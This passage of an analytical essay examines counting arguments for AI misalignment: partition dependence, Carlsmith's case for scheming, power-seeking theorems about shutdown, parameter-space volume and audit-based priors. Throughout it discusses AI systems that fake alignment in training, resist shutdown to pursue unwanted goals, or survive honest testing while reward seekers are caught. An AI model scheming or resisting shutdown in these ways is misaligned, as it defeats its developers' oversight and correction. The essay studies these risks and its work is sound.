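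Belrose answered that the choice of probabilities depends on their purpose. A detective who gives every resident an equal probability of guilt will do better than one who is certain the killer is the first Mortimer in the phone book, and one who uses demographic information will do better still. A neural network that had to name the killer without information would learn to give residents equal probabilities, but only because its training score was defined over residents. The detective has a similar reason to count people, since the aim is to convict the guilty person and spare the innocent. But Belrose argued that there is no privileged way to group possible goals, and that nobody is trying to name the one true goal from a fixed list of equally important ones.

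This answer explains why the suspects feel different, and it fits Williamson's defence of indifference, in which the police should choose between counting passengers and counting cabins based on their losses. But it doesn't favour a low credence in scheming. A developer who cares only whether a model is a schemer needs just two cells, and dividing credence equally between them gives scheming 1/2. Belrose wouldn't accept 1/2 either, and prefers to reason from whatever evidence can be found. Carlsmith is close to Belrose on this point, saying that good evidence about SGD's inductive biases would matter far more than the merits of any count.

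A different argument in Carlsmith's report uses the number of goals without relying on indifference. Suppose that once a model understands its situation, SGD moves it to the nearest goal that earns the highest reward. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and 100 Chinese ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest one is probably Chinese. If the locations are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability is 100/110, or about 0.91.

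Carlsmith adds that the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less if they are all in one neighbourhood. If they all share one address, they count as a single restaurant, and the probability that the nearest is Chinese drops to 1/11, or 0.09. Schemer goals may be clustered in this way, because turning a model that cares only about the current episode into any kind of schemer requires the same change, lengthening the time over which it cares about things.

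This argument holds up better when goals are divided more finely, because splitting a schemer goal into 31 trivial variants doesn't bring it any closer to where training starts. The argument depends on how far SGD has to travel to reach each goal and how independent those distances are. Both are facts about networks and training that can't be learned by listing possible goals. Carlsmith suspects that non-schemer goals often start out nearer, because early training has already pushed the model in their direction.

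### Weighing goals by length

Some defenders of counting arguments deny that they assigned equal probability to each function or goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose counting argument Carlsmith cites, told Belrose and Pope that their essay made a basic mathematical mistake about how simplicity relates to counting.

Suppose we choose a very long computer program by flipping a coin for each bit, and the computer reads only the bits it needs. If a task requires n particular bits at the start, a random program will perform it with probability 1/2^n. A short set of instructions therefore begins many more programs than a long one. Memorising 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits, because each answer is one of 19,999 possible numbers and needs about 14.3 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, programs that apply it outnumber those that memorise the sums by more than 2^13,000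 to one. We therefore get the right answer about overfitting by counting programs instead of functions.

Several people made this argument in the discussion under the essay. One argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, and that both still favour unwanted goals. A recipe that specifies "the goal is helpfulness" takes more bits than one that specifies only "the goal is" and leaves the rest to random bits, which will rarely produce a good goal. The training data doesn't rule out the shorter recipes, because a schemer with any goal will give the right answers in training.

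Another participant wondered what counting still contributed to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The number of wrong guesses is irrelevant because some guesses are far more probable than others. Defenders replied that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability. That is correct, but the conclusion then depends mainly on the relative probabilities.

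The same participant brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. An astronomical number of strange goals would have fitted the altered training equally well, but the agent learned none of them. It is encouraging that such a small change was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal.

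It is weak evidence about schemers, though, because the agent in the game couldn't have understood that it was in training, let alone planned around it. The defender of the recipe argument acknowledged this, and granted that counting provides negligible evidence of doom for systems that can't scheme. For more capable systems, the defender accepted that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and its story. If training favours fast programs as well as short ones, this extra computation makes schemers less likely. The size of the effect is unknown, and the defender suspected that it might be tiny.

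Weighting goals by description length removes the crudest form of partition dependence. If someone splits a goal into 32 variants that each take five more bits to describe, each variant gets 1/32 of the original weight and the total stays the same. But someone has to choose the language in which to measure length. Carlsmith notes that theorists often set this choice aside because switching programming languages adds only a constant to a program's length. A constant of 20 bits can change a goal's weight by a factor of about a million, which is enough to reverse the comparison between a schemer and a training saint.

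### Whether most ways of dividing goals agree

The boldest statements of the idea that unwanted goals vastly outnumber good ones come from Yudkowsky. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* traces the idea from a 2008 essay to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The 2008 essay considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, so any claim that at least one of them has a certain property has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be true.

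As an argument about what is possible, this is sound however anyone divides up the minds, because one dangerous mind is enough to make the claim true. But it provides no probability, because it doesn't address which minds people are likely to build. Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and sympathetic readers treat this possibility as a probability, and compares their reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a working protein is extremely unlikely to come together by chance, but overlook that evolution makes new proteins out of old ones. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so getting from one to the other is easy, even if both are rare among all possible proteins. AI developers likewise start from human data and existing models, and search for new models close to that starting point.

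Whether the 2025 book relies on counting is open to dispute. Its supporting material's answer to why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue begins "Because there are many ways to perform well in training," which sounds like counting. But *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, reads the book's thesis as resting on an analogy with evolution. Such an argument takes one case in which selection for one thing led to creatures that want others, and its strength depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection, not on how many goals an AI could have. Barnett suggests that developers might reward scheming by accident, because their training data sometimes gives dishonest models higher scores than honest ones. That argument doesn't depend on the number of possible goals either.

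Some defenders accept that no single list of goals is privileged. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay agreed that a counting argument always needs some measure, but claimed that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. In a similar dispute on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, a critic used Bertrand's chord to argue that counting goals means flattening a complicated mind into a simpler space, which can distort proportions just as the Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A defender answered that we could spread our uncertainty over many spaces, and that minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. Making the share large would require building very specific information about human values into the weighting.

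The best remaining form of the counting argument is the one that concedes partition dependence and tries to do without a preferred partition. If every reasonable partition gives a similar total credence in misalignment, it doesn't matter which one is right. Halpern and Koller's sets of priors work on the same principle.

The claim needs its own support, however. "Almost any way of dividing goals" is itself a statement about proportions, and neither goals nor the ways of dividing them come in a countable list. The critic on LessWrong made this point, calling the reply "a counting argument about counting arguments". A defender can avoid the problem by naming the partitions and checking them. For schemers, the four partitions in the table above give credences from 0.2 to 0.999. Only the row that lists goals by their content gives the high figure. Partitions of that kind are likely to agree with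 one another because they all contain the same long tail of strange goals, so ten of them provide little more support than one.

Even real agreement between ways of measuring the possibilities can mislead. The critic gave the example of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Only a tiny fraction of these organisms would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain tissue. No sensible way of measuring the set of sequences seems likely to change that. Yet natural selection produced clever animals with legs many times, because legs help animals survive. The rarity of legs among the possibilities would therefore have been a bad basis for predicting what evolution did.

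The defender answered that counting still provides some evidence even if better methods exist, just as a growing mole is a reason to worry before any biopsy. The critic agreed, but thought it should provide less the further the count is from how people actually train models. Neither side put a number on "some", so it is hard to say how far their credences should differ. Much of the disagreement between a "hefty" probability and a negligible one may be about how much evidence counting provides.

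Legs differ from goals in a way that favours the defender. Natural selection acts on legs directly, since an animal without them falls behind, whereas training acts on behaviour, and a schemer behaves like an aligned model throughout training. Rewarding good behaviour would favour good goals only if they were easier to learn, took less computation to run or were already in place before the model was able to scheme. Langosco's video game experiment suggests that intended goals can be easy to learn, and Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed for extra reasoning suggests that they may take less computation to run. How often either holds for capable models depends on training, not on how many goals are on the list.

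## Counting outcomes in theorems about power-seeking

Informal counting arguments count the goals an AI might have. Some mathematical results about power-seeking instead count the ways of assigning values to the outcomes an agent could bring about. These results bear on misalignment because an agent is misaligned, in the sense used here, if it disobeys its developers by resisting shutdown in order to pursue a goal they don't want. Although the results require no list of goals, any support they seem to give to a high credence in misalignment depends on which outcomes someone decides to count as different.

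### What "most reward functions" means

The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its model has a finite number of states, such as the positions in a video game, and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a plan that collects as much reward as possible. In the results on shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

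Suppose the agent can stay forever in the shutdown state or in one of three rooms, and the reward function gives these four states rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rewards can be arranged among the states in 24 ways, and these rearrangements make up the reward function's orbit. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements count for it as against it.

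The proof pairs up reward functions. If a function makes shutdown the best place to stay, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first room makes the first room best. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so no orbit can contain more functions that favour shutdown than functions that favour something else. The same argument shows that most reward functions lead the agent to end up somewhere other than the first room. But the agent can pass through the first room on its way elsewhere, whereas it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

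A share of an orbit is not a probability, because it weights all rearrangements equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. The share is a probability if each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 1/4.

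*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) made the result stronger and more general. In one example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make the ghost best and four make a fruit best. Now suppose n different rearrangements each turn a preference for one group of outcomes into a preference for another, and no two of them ever produce the same function. Every orbit then has at least n times as many functions favouring the second group as favour the first. The result also covers agents that don't optimise anything, if changing a parameter can redirect their choices. Larger groups of outcomes allow a larger n, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how many outcomes the list contains.

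### One shutdown outcome or nine

Now suppose the agent can choose which of nine messages its screen shows at shutdown. Counting each message as a separate outcome gives nine kinds of shutdown and three rooms. With independent random values, the agent prefers some kind of shutdown with probability 9/12, or 3/4. Turner and Tadepalli's ratio also reverses, because every orbit now has three times as many functions that favour shutdown as favour a room.

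The measure of power in the original theorem changes in the same way. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose among three rooms has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. If the agent could choose among nine shutdown states, shutdown would have a power of 9/10.

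These reversals depend on the assumption that the agent values the nine messages independently. The table includes cases where that assumption is relaxed and a case where the agent can't choose the message. Every value is drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, and the values of the three rooms are always independent.

| Description of shutdown | Values of the nine versions | Probability that the agent prefers shutdown |
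|---|---|---|
| One outcome | – | 0.25 |
| Nine messages, and the agent chooses | Independent | 0.75 |
| Nine messages, and the agent chooses | Correlation of 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Nine messages, and the agent chooses | Correlation of 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Nine messages, and the agent chooses | Identical | 0.25 |
| Nine messages, and chance chooses | Independent | 0.15 |

In the last row, shutdown is worth the average of nine values, which seldom exceeds the best of three. The row covers the objection that real shutdown is never a single outcome, since the world goes on afterwards in one of many ways. The agent doesn't get to choose among those ways, so dividing shutdown by what happens afterwards makes it less attractive.

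### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this kind of redescription to object to the theorem. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem's standard, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

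Defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then we could easily remove the danger by giving AI systems that option. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value Dreamland's states similarly because they are much alike, they give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. An agent that groups Dreamland's states into one could equally divide a single state into many, so we could predict little about its behavior from the number of states.

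The second reply is better, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it, but it may leave the defenders in a stronger position than Thorstad allows. An agent trained to run a factory probably doesn't care which sheep it counts, but it does care whether the factory runs. If so, its values for the states of Dreamland are strongly correlated while its values for different futures of the factory are not, so shutdown again has a low probability of being best. But this conclusion depends on a claim about what such agents care about, and the theorem provides no evidence for that claim.

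### Rearranged values and trained agents

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave, since it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values instead. In that case, an agent that accepts shutdown would do so only by luck, and developers who train many similar agents should expect many of them to resist shutdown.

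Thorstad shows why this doesn't follow by considering a person who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean a slightly different upbringing would have produced such a person. If the list also includes blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, the share of rearrangements that favour a crime rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the person is no more likely to have become a criminal.

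The example's force depends on how reliable the learning is. Most people learn not to rob old ladies, and Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would learn, even from imperfect training data, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will reject this prediction about training. But that doesn't make the rearrangements likely, since a flawed training process also produces some values much more often than others.

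Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but say these may be hard to find. Turner and Tadepalli add that training on a reward function doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants that reward. A forecast therefore needs to estimate which reward functions developers will write and which goals will result from training on them, neither of which the theorems establish.

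### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random. The agent, Sia, assigns a number to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it.

In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. With three or more, Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance, provided that the numbers come from a normal distribution. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities that Sia prefers each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 percent. How little an option leaves to chance is measured by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results. This measure is 1 for a certain result, but dividing that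 result into nine equally likely versions lowers it to 1/3, which is why shutdown did so badly in the last row of the table.

Sia also leans toward options that allow more choices later. Suppose a host offers a different prize each day, and Sia can take it or wait. If there are ten prizes and Sia values each one independently, the first is the best with probability 1/10, so Sia waits with probability 9/10. Gallow shows that this tendency, which resembles a preference for survival, can lead Sia to risk death. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. If the game allows ten rounds, there are eleven plans, from never playing to playing every time. Gallow supposes that Sia commits to a plan at the start and is equally likely to choose any of them. Ten of the eleven plans begin with pulling the trigger, so Sia pulls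 it with probability 10/11.

Finally, Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them and then certainly choose *a*. If Sia cares only about the prize, it strictly prefers to keep its desires half the time and is indifferent the other half, so it keeps them with probability 3/4 if it settles ties by tossing a coin. If Sia can also care about whether its desires change, the three possible results have independent values, and the probability falls to 2/3.

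Gallow calls the first version a small-world decision, because different acts can lead to the same world. The second version is a grand-world decision, in which the description of each world includes the act that produced it. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right choice for questions about catastrophe. If Sia wants above all to calculate digits of pi, we shouldn't rule out that it would rather keep calculating than stop to dismantle humanity. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

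### Long sequences of actions

Gallow's result about pairs of options extends to whole plans if Sia commits to one at the start, so any two plans are equally likely to be the better one. One objection is that predicting whether agents seek power requires the total probability that the best plan starts by gaining power, which a comparison between two plans doesn't provide. For example, one plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Each may be better than the other with probability 1/2, yet the best of all possible plans might still nearly always begin by improving technology.

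The objection raises the right question, but the answer depends on how the agent values similar outcomes. Suppose Sia starts at 0 on a number line and has ten turns. On each turn it can stay still or move one place left or right, or it can spend the first turn on better technology and then move ten places at a time. With small moves it can reach the 21 positions from −10 to 10, and with large moves it can reach the 19 multiples of ten from −90 to 90. Three positions are in both sets, so Sia can reach 37 in all.

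| What Sia wants | Technology is better | Small moves are better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent random value for each position | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| To get as close as possible to a random target between −90 and 90 | 83% | 10% | 7% |

In the first row, technology is no advantage, because the larger range contains slightly fewer positions that Sia can reach exactly. In the second row, nearby positions have similar values, so getting close to the best position is almost as good as reaching it. Most goals people give to machines are more like the second row. For example, a delivery robot that stops a metre from the door has nearly succeeded. Assigning independent values to every distinguishable outcome can therefore hide a real advantage of power, just as it can create a spurious attraction to Dreamland.

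### Power as a wider range of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for versions of the power-seeking claim that hold with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. The agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

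Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by a random utility function, which gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The distribution of these functions must be symmetric, meaning that rearranging the values among the outcomes never changes the probability. It must also give some probability to every region of possible functions and zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. Tarsney's assumptions are weaker than Gallow's in that the values don't have to be independent. But the symmetry condition is the principle of indifference applied to outcomes, and it requires a list of them. For example, a distribution that is symmetric over one shutdown and three rooms is not symmetric over nine shutdowns and three rooms.

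Four ways of comparing power give results of different strengths:

| Position A gives more power than position B if | A random agent chooses A over B |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | With probability above 1/2 |
| Interiority: B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so that A allows a shift in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion: A's range would include B's, and more, after someone relabelled the outcomes | With probability at least 1/2 |
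| Permuted interiority: B's range would lie strictly inside A's after relabelling | With probability above 1/2 |

Comparisons that allow relabelling are the most sensitive to changes in the list of outcomes. When shutdown is one outcome, relabelling it as a room makes it one of the options of an agent that can choose any of the three rooms, so staying on gives more power. When shutdown is nine outcomes, relabelling three of the messages as rooms shows that shutdown gives more power.

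Even with a fixed list of outcomes, a random agent isn't necessarily more likely to choose a position that has more options after relabelling. In Tarsney's example, one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other branch offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch has more options, but compared with the first branch, both shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first branch and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so a random agent chooses each branch with probability 1/2.

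Plain inclusion depends less on how outcomes are counted, because it doesn't compare different outcomes. Suppose an agent that stays on can enter any of the three rooms, or shut itself down later with exactly the same result as shutting down now. Staying on is then at least as good whatever the agent wants. If the agent's values are random and it settles ties by tossing a coin, it stays on with probability 7/8 when shutdown counts as one outcome and 5/8 when it counts as nine. Dividing shutdown into more outcomes weakens the preference for staying on but can't reverse it.

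This argument requires that shutting down later has the same result as shutting down now. Tarsney says that it takes "a modicum of idealization" to suppose that a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. In Gallow's grand worlds, a surviving agent couldn't do this, because a world in which the agent obeyed an order to shut down differs from one in which it ignored the order and stopped an hour later. Neither position then offers every outcome that the other does. Developers who train an agent to accept shutdown are trying to make it care about the difference between obeying and stopping later, so the difference is more than a matter of description.

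A finer description of the outcomes can also make interiority fail. Suppose someone divides every outcome according to whether a distant star has an odd or even number of planets. The agent can't affect that, so its range of lotteries no longer extends in every direction and interiority fails, even though an agent with no interest in the star would choose as before.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent values each outcome it likes at 1 and the rest at 0. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6. An agent that likes three outcomes expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one expects 1/3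 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Both types are compatible with symmetry, so predicting the choice requires knowing which type is more common. An agent's type can also depend on how the outcomes are listed. An agent that likes only shutdown likes one outcome in four if shutdown is listed as a single outcome, but nine in twelve if shutdown is divided into nine.

Power-seeking becomes more predictable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Having such power is close to the best available position for any utility function, and showing this doesn't require counting goals. Tarsney adds that drawbacks and risks can still make the attempt unattractive, and that the result may predict little in a world with many strong competitors. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. For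 example, if everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping that someone else proposed, each member has absolute power over the pizza.

### Which outcomes deserve to be told apart

One natural rule is to separate outcomes whenever the agent could care about the difference. Gallow's case for grand worlds relies on this idea, but by itself the rule separates too many outcomes. An agent could care about which message appears on its screen, and the probability of shutdown would then again be 3/4.

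A defender of the power-seeking theorems can answer that the rule for splitting outcomes must apply to the rooms too. If an agent in a room can also display one of nine messages, there are 27 room outcomes and nine shutdown outcomes, so the probability of preferring shutdown returns to 1/4. If the agent stays on long enough to display two messages in a row, each room has 81 versions, and the probability falls to 9/252, or less than 4 percent. An agent that stays on can usually affect the world in more ways than one that shuts down, so consistent splitting tends to favour staying on. Thorstad's Dreamland is an exception because the agent there remains endlessly active after withdrawing from the world.

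This answer explains why shutdown seemed a poor choice for most goals, but the figure of 4 percent is still correct only if the agent values every sequence of messages independently. If it doesn't care about messages, the probability is 1/4 however long it stays on. If training has made it care strongly about obeying a shutdown order, the probability could be close to 1. A narrower rule would separate outcomes only where training is likely to make the agent value them differently. Applying that rule requires evidence about what agents learn to value, such as whether models trained to accept shutdown still accept it when it prevents them from finishing a task.

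## Priors whose total does not change when the list is refined

Nobody has found a list of goals or outcomes that everyone has reason to accept. An analyst can instead assign probabilities in a way that gives "misaligned" the same total however finely someone divides it. Several methods do this, but each requires the analyst to settle something else first.

### Choosing the total before the parts

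The simplest method, suggested earlier for questioning experts, is for the analyst to set the total probability of "misaligned", say at 0.2, and then divide it among the kinds of misalignment.

The analyst still needs a reason for the 0.2. Equal shares can't provide one, because the answer then depends on which question comes first. Suppose there are three kinds of system (aligned, schemer and otherwise misaligned) and the analyst divides the probability equally at every step:

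| Order of the splits | Aligned | Schemer | Otherwise misaligned | Total for "misaligned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned or misaligned, then the kinds of misaligned | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Schemer or not, then the kinds of non-schemer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All three at once | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A top-down prior does protect against a subtler effect, which Halpern and Koller illustrate with birds. Someone learns only that half of all birds fly, and applies maximum entropy, the rule that picks the most even probabilities consistent with what is known. If the language has the words "bird" and "flies", there are four possible combinations, and an unknown object is a bird with probability 1/2. If the words are "bird" and "flying bird", only three combinations are possible, and the probability is 2/3. In the same way, learning that half of misaligned systems are schemers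 could raise the probability of misalignment, although the information concerns only how misaligned systems divide. An analyst who has fixed the probability of misalignment at 0.2 would split it into 0.1 for schemers and 0.1 for other misaligned systems.

An analyst who fixes the total can still raise it if they learn something from a longer list, as the engineer did after reading about deployment influence seekers.

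If the 0.2 comes from a survey, it includes any bias the survey question introduced, and corrections for that bias are fragile. A fact about how training produces systems would be a better source.

### The share of parameter space

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that developers set at random before training begins. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well. Some of those settings would make the network a schemer, some would make it aligned, and others would make it something else. If training produced each kind of network in proportion to its share of these settings, those shares would be the right probabilities. Dividing schemers into 31 subtypes would then leave their total probability unchanged, because the subtypes' shares would add up to the original share.

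Early evidence for this idea came from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). In its experiments, two variants of SGD found particular functions about as often as random draws of the parameters did, counting only the draws that made no training errors.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea on a wider range of networks and datasets, including images and film reviews. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often training arrived at each function. They used an approximation to estimate how often random sampling would give the same function. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, even though the probabilities under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. The smaller differences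 that remained depended on choices such as the optimiser and the number of examples per training step.

The method treated two networks as having the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test examples. Adding test examples would split many functions into several, but the probabilities of the pieces would add up to the original function's probability.

Later work conflicted on how well random sampling predicts training. Peleg and Hein (2024) sampled networks that fit up to 32 training examples and found that they generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data, found that the typical network that fits the data often does as well as a trained one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain the conflict by the amount of data. They studied small networks whose parameters could each take only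 two values, and estimated the most common test accuracy among all the networks that classified every training image correctly. For their base network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits the data | Network trained by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap shrank from 27 points to 7. It shrank less steadily in some of their other experiments, and trained networks were ahead in every one, even at 600 images.

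This matters for estimates of scheming because training includes few situations in which a schemer would behave differently from an aligned system, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight. When relevant data are scarce, the share of parameter space may be a poor guide to what training produces. The comparison is loose, though, since classifying digits is very different from acquiring goals, and the networks had at most about 150,000 parameters.

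Here the choice of partition becomes a choice of how to measure the space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the size of the region around a trained network in which other networks behave almost identically. Some of these regions had infinite ordinary volume, because changing certain parameters had no effect on behaviour. They therefore measured each region by the probability that a point drawn from the distribution developers use to set the starting parameters would fall inside it. Developers really do draw from that distribution, which gives a reason to choose this measure that was missing in the cube factory example.

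For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability of drawing something nearly identical to the trained network was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. No one could find such a network by random draws, but comparing the sizes of the regions that near-identical networks occupy could still be informative. Scherlis and Belrose found that a network deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images had a smaller region than a normal one, and they hope that such measurements can one day detect scheming. They think real training probably does not sample networks exactly in proportion to their share of the space and their fit to the data. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a low-error region depends on the size of the whole basin of parameter settings from which training descends to it.

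Their measure is closely related to weighting by description length, the method some defenders of counting arguments use. Taking the logarithm of a region's probability turns it into a length in bits, so the 360 million zeros become about 1.2 billion bits. Description length depends on a choice of language, and here the network's architecture serves as the language. Developers choose the architecture for practical reasons, so a theorist can't change it to suit an argument, but the developers' choice still affects the answer. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mingard's group in which putting networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened their bias toward simple functions and made them generalise worse.

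### The share of training runs

The most direct measure for predicting what a developer's next training run will produce is the share of runs that end in each kind of system. This share reflects everything SGD does, whether or not random sampling would do the same. The total for each kind also stays the same when that kind is subdivided. If 3 of 100 runs produce schemers, the total is still 3 after the schemers are divided into 31 kinds.

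The difficulty is deciding which runs to count. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. It reports results for 11 open models, each tested with two random seeds. The model trained on insecure code was significantly less aligned, at the 5 percent level, than the one trained on secure code in 7 of the 22 comparisons, or 32 percent. But someone interested in large systems might count only the four models with more than 100 billion parameters, which gives 5 of 8, or 63 percent. The seven smaller models give 2 of 14, or 14 percent.

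None of these is a rate of misalignment in the sense used here, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad data and measured their answers, not whether they would defy their developers to pursue a goal. A study that did measure goals would have the same problem, because a future system shares some features with large models, some with models from the same company, and some with models trained by the same method, and each group may have a different rate.

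Small details of training can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, largely because the responses in the datasets differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly. In contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning schedules did not lead to meaningfully better-aligned models at similar training error. An analyst therefore needs experiments to decide which runs are comparable.

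Such experiments are usually small. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) argues for treating each training run as one observation, because pooling many test answers from the same run can understate how much runs vary. The study had only 4 or 5 runs per condition. If 10 percent of runs produced a misaligned system, a set of 5 runs would include no misaligned system 59 percent of the time.

The runs that matter most are also the ones developers keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 runs produce 60 aligned systems, 30 reward seekers and 10 schemers. The developers run honest tests, discard the 25 reward seekers they catch, and release the rest. The share of misaligned systems falls from 40 percent of all runs to 20 percent of released systems, but the share of schemers rises from 10 to 13 percent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses this effect of testing, and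 argues more generally that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets them selected.

On that account, reward seekers, schemers and well-tuned kludges can all earn the maximum reward, so selection alone doesn't determine which of them training will produce. That also depends on what the post calls implicit priors, which include preferences for simple goals and fast computation, habits from earlier training on human text, and the counting argument for schemers. Someone who used the model to estimate the share of runs would therefore depend on the list again at this step, unless they replaced the count with measurements.

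### Prior weights as imaginary audits

If developers had audited many comparable systems, they could estimate the rate of misalignment from the results. They would still need a prior, and a common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the long-run shares of several categories. The analyst gives each cell a prior weight, which works like a number of imaginary audits. After n real audits,

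probability that the next system falls in a cell = (audits in that cell + its prior weight) / (n + total prior weight).

Suppose developers audit 10 systems without error and find 1 misaligned. If each cell has a prior weight of 1, a list of "aligned" and "misaligned" gives a probability of 2/12, or 0.17, that the next system is misaligned. A list of one aligned and nine misaligned kinds gives (1 + 9)/(10 + 10), or 0.50. With 100 audits and 1 misaligned system, the two lists give 0.02 and 0.09.

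The formula is a weighted average of the prior and the observed frequency, like the linear formula for judged probabilities. The weight on equal shares, λ, is the total prior weight divided by the sum of n and that total. It is 2/12 for the two-cell list and 10/20 for the ten-cell list. The longer list distorts the answer both by raising the misaligned share of the cells from 0.5 to 0.9 and by tripling the weight on that share.

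Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, compares several priors that statisticians have proposed for people who know nothing in advance. This table applies them to the audits and adds a top-down prior:

| Prior | 1 of 10 misaligned: 2 cells, 10 cells | 1 of 100 misaligned: 2 cells, 10 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes–Laplace: 1 per cell | 0.17, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.09 |
| Jeffreys: 1/2 per cell | 0.14, 0.37 | 0.01, 0.05 |
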